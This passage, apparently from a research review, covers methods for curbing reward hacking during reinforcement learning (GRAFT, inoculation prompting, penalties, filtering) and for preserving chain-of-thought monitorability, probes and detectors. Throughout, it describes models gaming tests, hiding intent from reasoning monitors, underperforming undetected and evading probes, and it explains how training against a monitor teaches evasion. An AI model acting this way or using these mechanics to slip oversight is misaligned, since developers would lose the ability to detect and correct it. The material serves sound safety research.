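The model may try fewer undetectable hacks because, once it can earn the reward by replacing the test, it gains little from discovering that deleting a rule also works. In the number game, undetectable hacks never became common even while both adapters were active. This can't explain the 32-billion-parameter experiment, where the transcripts were fixed in advance, or the toy environments in which the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training.

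Each undetected hack may also produce a smaller update, because the gradient on a token's logit, 1 − p, shrinks as the token's probability p rises. Suppose the forget adapter has learned from examples containing "actually" that emphatic words are rewarded, and this raises the probability of "indeed" from 0.01 to 0.9. In an example containing "indeed", the gradient on that word's logit then falls from 0.99 to 0.1 for both adapters.

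The third explanation is that the forget adapter absorbs most of whatever update remains. The evidence for this is weak because gradient sizes did not differ clearly between the two adapters in exploratory tests, unlike in Shilov and colleagues' pretraining work.

None of the three obviously explains why the 32-billion-parameter model hacked less than it had before training. A model that had learned nothing from the hacks should have hacked about 30% of the time when asked, as the perfectly filtered model did. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that the forget adapter learned hacking so strongly that the model with both adapters hacked more often than hacks appeared in the unlabelled transcripts. Training on those transcripts would then have pushed the retain adapter away from hacking.

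### Where GRAFT fails

These explanations depend on the detected hacks resembling the undetected ones. In one toy environment, the model answered addition problems and earned extra reward for the same four emphatic words. The original monitor caught only "indeed", which appeared in about four-fifths of the hacks at the start of training. When the researchers reversed the monitor so that it caught only the other three words, the final model hacked about 60% of the time. In two other environments, a similar reversal made little difference because the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks.

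The share of recognisable hacks that the monitor flags seems to matter less. The researchers lowered it from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%, and GRAFT left less hacking than a penalty did at every level. Its most common weakness was that it often did worse at the intended task. Unflagged trajectories update both adapters, so some useful skill may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed.

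GRAFT can also let hacking replace honest attempts. In one version of a number-sorting task, the model couldn't distinguish the prompts that allowed hacks, so it tried to hack all of them. It produced no honest answers, so the retain adapter had nothing to learn from. A penalty did slightly better because it changed what the model tried. Anchor training helps with a related problem. Without it, performance fell nearly to zero in two of the toy environments, though anchor training made no significant difference in the number game.

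Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often GRAFT would be worth using. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the monitors were simple programs with clearly defined blind spots, and the tasks took a single step. A language model judge would make messier mistakes. GRAFT also requires developers to run a model that is actively learning to hack, which is harmless in a number game but could be dangerous if the model is an agent with access to real systems.

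### Asking for the hack during training

An easier way to shrink the unwanted update is to ask for the behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on flawed examples with an instruction that requested the flaw, such as writing code that works only on the visible test, then removed the instruction after training. Even when every training example was a hack, Qwen-2-7B wrote correct programs more often than before fine-tuning under two of the four instructions they tried. The model had probably learned the syntax and format of the examples without adopting the cheating.

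Their simple model of the effect resembles the second explanation for GRAFT:

change in the behaviour = k × (rate that training rewards − rate that the instruction already elicits)

The change here is measured without the instruction, and k is the share of the training effect that remains without it. Suppose a model hacks 20% of the time, its training data would push it to 90%, and k is 1. If the instruction raises hacking to 80% before training, training adds only 10 points, and the model ends at 30% without the instruction. If the instruction raises hacking to 95%, training lowers it by 5 points, and the model ends at 15%. In a small test with eight traits, k was usually close to 1.

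The formula implies that developers should choose the instruction that elicits the most bad behaviour. In four settings, instructions that elicited more of it tended to protect the model better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But none of the instructions made Qwen-2-7B hack at all before training, and they still protected it. Something else must have protected the model in that case, most likely that it learned to hack only when asked.

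In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found evidence for both processes. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish less surprising, which reduced the pressure to change the model's general behaviour. A control prompt that resembled a successful one but didn't describe the unwanted behaviour gave no protection. But other prompts could still bring out the inoculated traits fairly easily, so the models had learned more than their ordinary answers showed.

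Experiments with reinforcement learning have given mixed results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the number game, two models hacked nearly all the time with the instruction and almost never without it. Ward and colleagues found that the method reduced but did not eliminate hacking in their version of the game, and that it matched GRAFT when only half of the prompts allowed hacks. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), protection varied greatly between runs of the same setup, and some models learned the hack almost completely.

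Inoculation prompting can leave a model with bad behaviour that a user's prompt might happen to trigger. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more likely to misbehave when asked to. GRAFT also makes the behaviour conditional, but it depends on parameters that the developers delete before release. The 32-billion-parameter model refused to hack when asked, which suggests that deleting those parameters can make a difference.

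Preventative steering works on the model's internal activations instead of its prompt. The developers find a direction in those activations that separates hacking from honest trajectories, add it throughout training and remove it afterwards. Because the added direction already supplies the unwanted behaviour, training does less to build that behaviour into the parameters. In the number game, preventative steering reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT.

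*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a frozen adapter that already has the unwanted trait. Developers attach the adapter during training and remove it at release. Across nine setups, this method gave a better average trade-off between suppressing the trait and keeping useful skills than either prompting or steering, although the size of the advantage is uncertain. It also works for behaviours that no prompt can elicit from the model. GRAFT's forget adapter is similar but learns the trait during the same training run. GRAFT did better than a fixed adapter in the 32-billion-parameter experiment, which suggests that smaller updates don't fully explain GRAFT's success.

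### Making penalties and filters work better

Penalties and filters are simpler than routing, so developers may prefer to improve them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. They ran each experiment ten times. With a penalty based on either a probe or a language-model judge, the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

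A monitor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well it suppresses hacking. For comparison, the researchers made artificial monitors by flipping some of the correct labels at random, which introduced errors but no blind spot to exploit. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy.

With a 90% accurate monitor, hacking earned less reward on average than an honest attempt. A program received 0.5 for running and 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. Hacking therefore earned an average of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and had a 10% chance of being falsely flagged, so it averaged 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. A real monitor might also miss 10% of hacks, but if those hacks share a recognisable feature, the model can learn to produce only that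 kind and earn 3.5 every time.

The models found such features. After training against the judge, 29% of hacks included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without a monitor, and the judge was slightly less accurate on hacks with these explanations. The changes also made three other judges, which were not used in training, 30 to 34% less accurate.

Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking but also put more pressure on the model to evade the monitor. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. Filtering creates less of this pressure. When the monitor was a probe, filtering prevented the model from changing its internal activations to avoid detection, but hacks that the probe had missed from the start still spread. With the judge, filtering worked no better than a penalty.

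Filtering can allow some reward hacking even when the labels are correct. In *Steering RL Training*, which used an earlier version of the same programming task, a penalty based on correct labels kept hacking at about 0%, while filtering with those labels let it rise to 0.9%. Some programs overwrote the test function but also solved the problem, so they didn't count as hacks and stayed in the training data. Reinforcing them also encouraged the overwriting. The failure can be much larger when the monitor flags too much. In one run, filtering removed over half of the trajectories, and the few hacks the monitor had missed came to dominate the updates.

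Wong and colleagues also found that easier problems reduced hacking. A model that can often earn the reward honestly has less to gain from cheating. Without any monitor, every run on the hardest problem set learned to hack, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set.

They then combined these lessons in two other tasks, using easier problems and monitors that flagged more readily, along with filtering for probes and a more capable judge for penalties. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, hacking fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts, but the improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 percentage points. No method in their experiments eliminated hacking without reducing performance.

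Ward and colleagues suggest that developers with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing. The penalties would make learning more efficient but might teach the model to evade those monitors. Routing would not reward evasion, but a hack that the routing monitors missed could still reach the retain adapter and survive the deletion.

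## Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

Developers who train reasoning models usually reward the final answer, or the result of an agent's actions, and leave the chain of thought ungraded. They do this partly to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. A monitor that reads the reasoning can often see the model planning a reward hack, which it would otherwise have to infer from the finished code.

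The chain of thought is informative for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Language models learn from human text, so the reasoning that helps them most tends to be in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever reasoning leads to a high reward, regardless of how it looks to a reader. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the chain of thought as "a private space" in which a model can think without punishment.

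Once a grader scores the reasoning, the model can get more reward by changing its plans or by changing only how it describes them. An innocent-looking transcript is then much weaker evidence of innocent behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations, calls the chance to monitor reasoning "new and fragile".

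### When a monitor's verdict entered the reward

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025), which describes a monitor run during the training of what was then the company's most advanced model. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, prompted to look for reward hacking in coding tasks. During training, the stronger model found two hacks that worked in nearly every task. The researchers could later count both reliably with simple text searches. A monitor given only the model's actions and outputs caught 60% of these hacks, while one also given the chain of thought caught 95% and flagged one of the two hacks before the researchers noticed it.

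They then tested whether the monitor could also serve as a training signal. They trained a less advanced reasoning model on coding tasks in which it could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the originals. The monitor in this experiment read only the reasoning.

When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more and more, and halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case. In another run, the model earned the reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This model cheated less and solved more problems honestly. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall, the share of cheating it caught, fell to near zero.

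Early in training, the second model produced more honest solutions than the first and cheated no more often. Baker and colleagues could tell when that stopped being true only because they had the original tests as an independent measure. A developer without such a measure would have seen a more capable model and a monitor that had stopped flagging cheating.

The researchers also tried keeping the monitor out of training and using it afterwards to reject flagged answers, drawing up to 32 answers until one passed. With the model that had never trained against the monitor, few accepted answers involved cheating, but from midway through training, often none of the 32 answers passed. With the model that had trained against it, cheating among accepted answers rose quickly from about a quarter of the way through training.

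These hacks were simple enough for the model to carry out without reasoning about them, and a monitor with access to the model's actions as well would have been much more likely to catch them. More complicated hacks may be harder to carry out without a written plan. Baker and colleagues still advise developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning. Developers who follow this advice accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model in exchange for readable reasoning, a trade-off Baker and colleagues call a "monitorability tax".

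They also identify a weaker pressure in their own practice. When the monitor flagged a hack, staff repaired the task that had allowed it. Tasks whose hacks came with uninformative reasoning went unrepaired, so later training could continue to reinforce those hacks. This outer loop resembles the one that undermined myopic training, because it selects on the monitor's verdict without putting that verdict in the reward. Baker and colleagues found no evidence that it affected their models.

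### How an output penalty reaches the reasoning

A developer might try to avoid these problems by showing graders only the final output. Baker and colleagues suspected that this would not fully protect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the effect in small experiments and named it feedback spillover.

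The policy gradient shows how spillover happens. Let z be the reasoning, y the output that follows it, T the reward for completing the task and P the penalty on the output, which is zero or negative. The log-probability of the whole response is the log-probability of z plus the log-probability of y given z. The gradient is therefore the average of two terms:

(T + P) × gradient of log p(z) + (T + P) × gradient of log p(y | z)

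The first is the reasoning term and the second is the output term. P depends only on the output, but it multiplies both.

Suppose a model always completes its task by cheating, so that T is 1, and loses 1 whenever its output admits to this. The output admits it 80% of the time after frank reasoning and 20% of the time after vague reasoning. Frank reasoning then earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on average, and vague reasoning earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Reinforcement learning will make vague reasoning more common, even though no grader reads the reasoning. The researchers call this conditional spillover, because the output is conditioned on the reasoning before it. The pressure disappears if the model learns to give the same output after either kind of reasoning, but nothing then restores the frank reasoning that training has removed.

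The output term causes parametric spillover. It changes the weights so that the model writes fewer admissions in its outputs, and the same weights also produce the reasoning. Training the outputs therefore changes the reasoning to the extent that both depend on the same parameters, as with the two outputs of the toy model in the first section.

Masking the reasoning out of the loss would remove the reasoning term, which would eliminate conditional spillover but not parametric spillover. It would also remove the training signal that T gives the reasoning, which the model needs to learn to reason well.

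### Mind and face, and reward targeting

In a follow-up paper later in 2025, the same team tested a separate remedy for each kind of spillover. Reward targeting drops the penalty from the reasoning term:

T × gradient of log p(z) + (T + P) × gradient of log p(y | z)

In the example, frank and vague reasoning now both earn 1, so training doesn't favor either. The model still learns which reasoning solves the task. Myopic training also restricts which rewards count towards which actions, but by time instead of by kind of text.

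The other remedy, "mind and face", is based on a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo. One model, the mind, writes the reasoning, and another, the face, reads it and writes the output. The output term updates only the face, so training it to produce presentable outputs can't change the reasoning through shared weights. But the mind still trains on the total reward, so it remains exposed to conditional spillover unless the developer also uses reward targeting. With both remedies, the penalty no longer enters any update to the mind. GRAFT likewise steers an unwanted update away from the parameters that developers want to protect.

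The team tested the remedies in three environments and averaged ten runs of each method:

- **Terminal task.** Qwen3-8B had to submit an answer to a program that checked it. The researchers randomised the correct answer, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it from the program. They penalised outputs that mentioned the program, using either a word match or a language-model judge.
- **Polynomials.** A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. The penalty applied if the output contained the derivative in fully expanded form.
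- **Questions with hints.** Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were random but appeared in a hint. The penalty applied if the output mentioned the hint.

| Environment | Reasoning after training with the penalty | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal task | Mentioned reading the answer less often | No spillover, and reward stayed high |
| Polynomials | Expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, at the same reward |
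| Questions with hints | Mentioned the hint much less often | Mentions near the level without a penalty, but reward close to zero |

In the third environment, the remedies' benefits clearly did not justify the lost reward. Each remedy on its own also kept the hint visible in the reasoning and reduced the reward, though by less. Since the reward there was the task score plus the penalty, a total near zero could mean that the model got the answers wrong, that its outputs kept mentioning the hint, or both.

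A reader objected that the polynomial result was not a case of hidden behaviour. In the other two environments, the model could not succeed without the behaviour that its reasoning stopped mentioning. In the polynomial task, the penalised behaviour was writing the expanded derivative, so if the derivative was absent, the model had stopped the behaviour. The researchers agreed and now treat the result as evidence that an output penalty can greatly change the kind of reasoning a model does, rather than as an example of obfuscation.

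Rohin Shah had already raised several caveats about the original research note. Its main experiment used one task, which the researchers had altered so that only cheating could succeed, and the cheating needed little or no reasoning. The judge saw the model's explanation of each command but not the command, which Shah considered about as close as one could get to grading the reasoning without reading it. The share of tasks solved also dropped by 11 percentage points as the judge's measure of openness in the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13. Shah thought this might mean that rewards which encourage obfuscation are uncompetitive, or that safety penalties do reduce the bad behaviour.

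Luke Marks, one of the researchers, accepted the caveats but replied that those runs had lasted only 10,000 episodes. In a run of 40,000, the measure fell to 0.05 while the model solved 87% of tasks, more than the shorter runs' average of 82.6%. Marks added that the team had not needed to search for settings that produced spillover. The word penalties were the first they tried, and they needed only a few versions of the judge's prompt.

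Tomek Korbak suggested in the same discussion that a penalty on one word might just make that word less likely everywhere, which would not work for subtler kinds of concealment. Korbak also expected spillover to shrink in larger models with more training in reasoning. The follow-up's judges and additional tasks partly address the first point, but all its models were small. The experiments show that spillover happens, but not how large it is in models like those companies now release.

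### Reasoning graded by accident

Keeping reasoning away from graders has also been hard in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of its episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning also reached graders, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to prevent this.

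Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, argues that reading exactly what the graders received in 100 random episodes would have caught the larger error. About eight of those episodes would have contained reasoning, and the chance of seeing none would have been roughly 1 in 4,000. The same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error, so Redwood also proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the reward changes.

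Anthropic's claims about the safety of its models did not rely much on readable reasoning, so Redwood does not treat these mistakes as typical of the company's safety work. It worries that similar mistakes could go unnoticed in a more dangerous model. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt also guesses that the mistakes are not the main reason Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models don't separate thinking from output very sharply and sometimes think in the output, so training on outputs shapes both. If so, that would be spillover in production models.

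OpenAI later disclosed a similar problem. It built a system to detect graded reasoning, used it to check past training runs and found that some graders had seen the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small, because access to the reasoning had made no easily measured difference to the grader's scores and the model's monitorability score had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability score unaffected.

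Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts this conclusion and estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern comes from the size of the training run, because an effect too weak to measure in one episode can add up over many. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not have detected a disagreement in 1% of cases. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood supposes it might have, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on the loss of monitorability has used.

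This calculation assumes that pressure adds up linearly, so a grader influenced slightly by the reasoning in many episodes has the same effect as one influenced strongly in a few. Redwood says that simple policy gradients with small learning rates would behave this way, and knows of no strong evidence against the assumption. OpenAI also ran experiments in which grading the reasoning did not obfuscate it. All but one of them put pressure on more samples than the accident did in any released model. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties those experiments measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but doubts that every property changes at the same speed.

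Redwood Research worries most about a property that would be rare. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalized it only in those episodes. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance that something like this happened at about 3%. The model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action as the model planned it, but the developers would have lost early evidence that the model had goals they did not intend.

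Redwood also warns against focusing on accidental grading. OpenAI trains some models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on uninformative habits of reasoning, and ordinary output training could spill over into the chain of thought in every episode. Either might matter more than accidental grading in 1.5% of episodes.

### Falling scores without direct grading

In December 2025, the outlook for ungraded reasoning was fairly good. OpenAI had built 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, that test whether a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it used a hint. During two of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A small model that thought for longer could perform as well as a larger model run at low effort and be easier to monitor,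 though it used more computing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The decline extended to full-context monitoring, in which the monitor sees the model's actions as well as its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" at most output lengths.

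Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers measure this by asking a model to follow a rule in its chain of thought while it solves a problem. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI had earlier called reasoning models' inability to do this "reassuring for AI safety".

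OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability and says that it did not put direct pressure on the reasoning. Outside commentators doubt that capability explains the whole decline, since it was larger than earlier trends suggested. If OpenAI is right, though, withholding the gradient is not enough to preserve monitorability. A model may write down a plan because the task is too hard to do otherwise, or because nothing has discouraged it from doing so. Leaving the reasoning ungraded avoids discouraging the model, but models will still have less need to write plans down as they learn to do more without writing anything. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can conceal its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

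Other parts of training can also make a model's reasoning stop matching its behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two reinforcement learning runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks despite instructions not to. One run included a KL penalty, a common term that discourages a model from moving far from its original token probabilities. Only the model from that run gave reasoning that did not match its actions. A KL penalty normally applies to reasoning tokens too, so it can influence the reasoning even if no grader reads it. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens.

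OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research, and it monitors full trajectories, including the reasoning, during internal use. It also says the results make it more important to develop auditing methods that don't rely on the chain of thought. Google DeepMind found a similar mixture when it tested Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to.

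### Training the reasoning to be informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that ordinary training gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning informative, so developers should supply one rather than leave the reasoning alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three kinds of task with a loophole. One used difficult mathematics problems, where any negative number earned the same reward as the correct answer. In another, the model translated theorems into the formal language Lean and could earn the reward with a meaningless statement that compiled.

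In both tasks, the accuracy of a monitor that read the reasoning dropped sharply even though the models were trained on the task reward alone. Rewarding the models for satisfying the monitor made the problem worse, as it had for Baker and colleagues. These results show that an ungraded chain of thought can become uninformative even without a penalty on the reasoning or the output. Large reasoning models may not lose monitorability this way, since the models tested were small and the mathematics prompt hinted at the loophole.

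Their remedy is an additional reward based on mutual information, which here measures how much the reasoning helps to predict the output. The model writes several responses to the same prompt. For each one, the program calculates how likely the output was after its own reasoning and compares this with its average likelihood after all the chains of thought in the group:

reward = log p(output | own reasoning) − log (average of p(output | each reasoning in the group))

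Suppose there are four responses, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning in each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.275), or about 1.07. If the output had been equally likely after all four, a reader would have learned nothing specific about it from its reasoning, and the reward would be 0. The program also divides by the length of the output, which this example leaves out.

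This reward needs neither labels nor a monitor's verdict. When the researchers added it to training that also rewarded satisfying the monitor, the monitor's accuracy stayed high. Cheating disappeared in the coding task, never emerged in the mathematics task and became less common in Lean. On coding and mathematics, final accuracy was close to that of models trained with a reward for leading the monitor to the right verdict, which requires knowing that verdict.

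They also had a language model score how completely the reasoning covered the steps to the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. In mathematics, models trained to satisfy the monitor scored 3.27, almost the same as the 3.33 achieved with the mutual-information reward, even though the first group was fooling the monitor. This measure deserves caution because reasoning can look complete to a judge and still mislead a monitor about what the model will do.

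*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, applies the idea after ordinary training has finished, using the mutual-information reward without any task reward. By design, the reward's gradient updates only the reasoning tokens. A separate penalty, for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, updates only the output tokens. This penalty discourages the model from earning the reward by giving old phrases new private meanings. A cap on the reward concentrates training on the least informative reasoning.

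They tested this on models whose reasoning had lost information in three different ways:

| Cause of the loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for shorter reasoning | Score of 3.48 out of 4, down from 3.79 | 56% of the loss recovered |
| Training against a monitor | Monitor caught 1.4% of hacks | 37.4% |
| Training on documents about monitoring | Monitor caught 39.5% of deceptive replies | 93.1% |

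The first model kept 80% of the savings from its shorter reasoning. The third model had learned to conceal product defects from customers, and was then trained on synthetic documents that described a monitor and the threat of shutdown. Training on these documents put no reward pressure on its reasoning, so training text can also make a chain of thought uninformative.

The second result should be read alongside the drop in the model's rate of hacking, from 86.3% to 26.6%. Undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model hacked less, and the monitor still missed more than half of the hacks that remained. Anwar and colleagues call this "replacement", meaning that the model changes both its reasoning and its behaviour. In what they call "revelation", the model behaves the same way but admits it. Both make the model safer to use, but developers learn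 more about what the model was already inclined to do only through revelation.

Longer reasoning does not explain the gains. A model rewarded for each reasoning token wrote about as much reasoning as the model in the second row, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its hacks. The method also helped models that had not been damaged first. On three safety benchmarks, both monitors and a probe on the model's activations became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether a reply would be harmful.

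This is still a reward on the reasoning, so a model might learn to satisfy it without becoming more open. In the first paper, Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, how the reward worked. With a general description, 55% of its chains of thought contained at least two copies of the answer, up from 4% under the normal prompt. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases, and the reward rose only slightly. Copying adds little reward because an answer that is likely after every chain of thought in the group gets no credit. A code that only the model understood would still score well, because the reward measures how well the model can predict its own output from the reasoning. The penalty in the later method discourages such codes but doesn't rule them out.

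The case for leaving reasoning ungraded rests on the failures of rewards that trained models to satisfy a specific monitor. A mutual information reward avoids that incentive, and in Anwar and colleagues' experiments it helped monitors that were not used in training. They have not yet shown that the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion, and they tested no model as capable as Astra, which can already do some harmful tasks while writing little reasoning that a monitor could use.

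## Probes and monitors that are never trained against

As models write down less of their reasoning, developers are turning to their internal activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on near-term safety work. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

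Probes can read some of what a model leaves unwritten, but training can spoil them just as it can spoil a reasoning monitor.

### How to fit a probe without changing the model

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the basic method. They run a network on labelled examples, record the activations h at one layer and fit a linear classifier to predict the labels:

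f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are the probe's own parameters, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Fitting adjusts W and b to make the correct labels as likely as possible. The problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local solution. To build a deception probe, a developer would record activations from honest and deceptive answers and label them accordingly.

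The network computes the probe's input, h, so gradients from the probe's loss would normally flow back into the network and change its weights. Alain and Bengio block this with a stop-gradient or by keeping the two sets of parameters separate. They compare probes to thermometers and mark each one in their diagrams with a diode, which lets current through in only one direction.

Suppose a probe reads a single activation, h = 2, with a weight of 1, and gives an 88% probability that an answer is deceptive. If the answer is deceptive, the gradient of the probe's fitting loss on h is −0.12. Without the stop-gradient, the network would learn to raise h, and the probe would partly be measuring its own effect on the network. If the developer instead penalised the network for being flagged, using the loss −log(1 − 0.88), the gradient on h would be +0.88, about seven times as large and in the opposite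 direction. The network would then learn to lower h. It could do so by giving up deception or by representing deception in a way that the probe doesn't read, and this gradient doesn't favour giving up deception.

Alain and Bengio suggested training a network to make some of its layers less useful to linear classifiers, and wondered whether this would handicap the network or whether it would adjust. They noted that probes used this way would become invasive.

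A probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. In one experiment with a small network for classifying handwritten digits, passing the images through layers with random, untrained weights reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Similarly, a successful deception probe shows that a model's activations contain evidence of deception, but not that the model uses that evidence when it deceives. Training against the probe could therefore remove the evidence without removing the deception.

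### Where the probe's verdict goes

Developers can keep a probe's output out of training or include it in the reward. If they include it, they can run the probe on the activations of the model being trained or on those of a frozen copy that processes the model's text.

| Arrangement | Activations the probe reads | How training could lower the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement only | The trained model's | Only as a side effect of other training |
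| Verdict in the reward | The trained model's | By changing the text or the activations |
| Reward from a frozen copy | The copy's | By changing the text |

Let R be a reward that depends on the text y and on the activations h. If h comes from the model in training, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

average of (R × gradient of log p(y)) + average of (gradient of R through h)

The usual policy gradient doesn't differentiate the reward, so it keeps only the term that makes high-reward outputs more likely. Backpropagating through the probe adds a second term, which directly adjusts the model's activations to improve the score. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the second term is zero because training never changes the copy.

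The first part remains in both cases, and it reinforces any text the probe scores well, honest or not. It can also change the trained model's activations indirectly, since the same weights produce the activations and the text.

### Checking a model and training it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) describes a developer who has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, 90% of which would produce a misaligned one. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail, but a small change in the weights would let any misaligned model pass it.

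If the developer adds the test to the loss, MacDermott expects training to find that small change. The finished model passes, but its probability of being aligned is still about 10%. If the developer instead leaves the test out of training, discards any model that fails and tries another idea, the first model to pass is aligned with probability 50%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, since 9% of all candidates (0.1 × 0.9) are aligned and pass, and another 9% (0.9 × 0.1) are misaligned and pass. The 10% for a model trained on the test is a judgement about what gradient descent would do.

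MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. This works if the strangers don't expect the question. If a poster around the corner shows the sentence and offers a million pounds for a translation, people who speak no French will look up the translation.

The value of checking depends on the detector and on how many candidates are misaligned to begin with. Suppose a detector flags 80% of misaligned models and 10% of aligned ones, and let m be the share of candidates that are misaligned. The probability that a passing model is misaligned is

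0.2m / (0.2m + 0.9(1 − m))

| Misaligned candidates | Misaligned models flagged | Passing models that are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 18% |
| 50% | 5% | 51% |
| 99% | 80% | 96% |

In the second row, training against the detector has cut its detection rate to 5% without making any model more aligned. A pass is now weak evidence of misalignment, because misaligned models pass 95% of the time and aligned ones only 90%. But the developer would see the overall pass rate rise from 55% to 92.5%, which looks like success.

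Training against the detector might also make some models aligned, which is the reason for trying it. In this example, the training would have to reduce the share of misaligned candidates from 50% to about 17% for a passing model to be as trustworthy as one that passed a detector that was never trained against.

As the last row shows, if nearly every candidate is misaligned, most of the models that pass will be misaligned too, even though nobody has weakened the detector. MacDermott accepts this and suggests that several decent, independent detectors could together perform as well as a very good one. Three independent detectors with the rates above would reduce the misaligned share of passing models from 96% to about 52%. Real detectors would probably help less, since those built on similar data tend to miss similar cases.

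### When developers act on the result

Discarding flagged models also selects for models that evade the detector, but much more weakly than training against the detector does. Filtering can multiply the share of any type of model by at most one divided by the pass rate. In the even-odds example, 55% of candidates pass, so a type's share can grow to at most about 1.8 times its original size. If one candidate in 1,000 were a misaligned model that always evaded the detector, filtering would raise that share to about 1.8 in 1,000.

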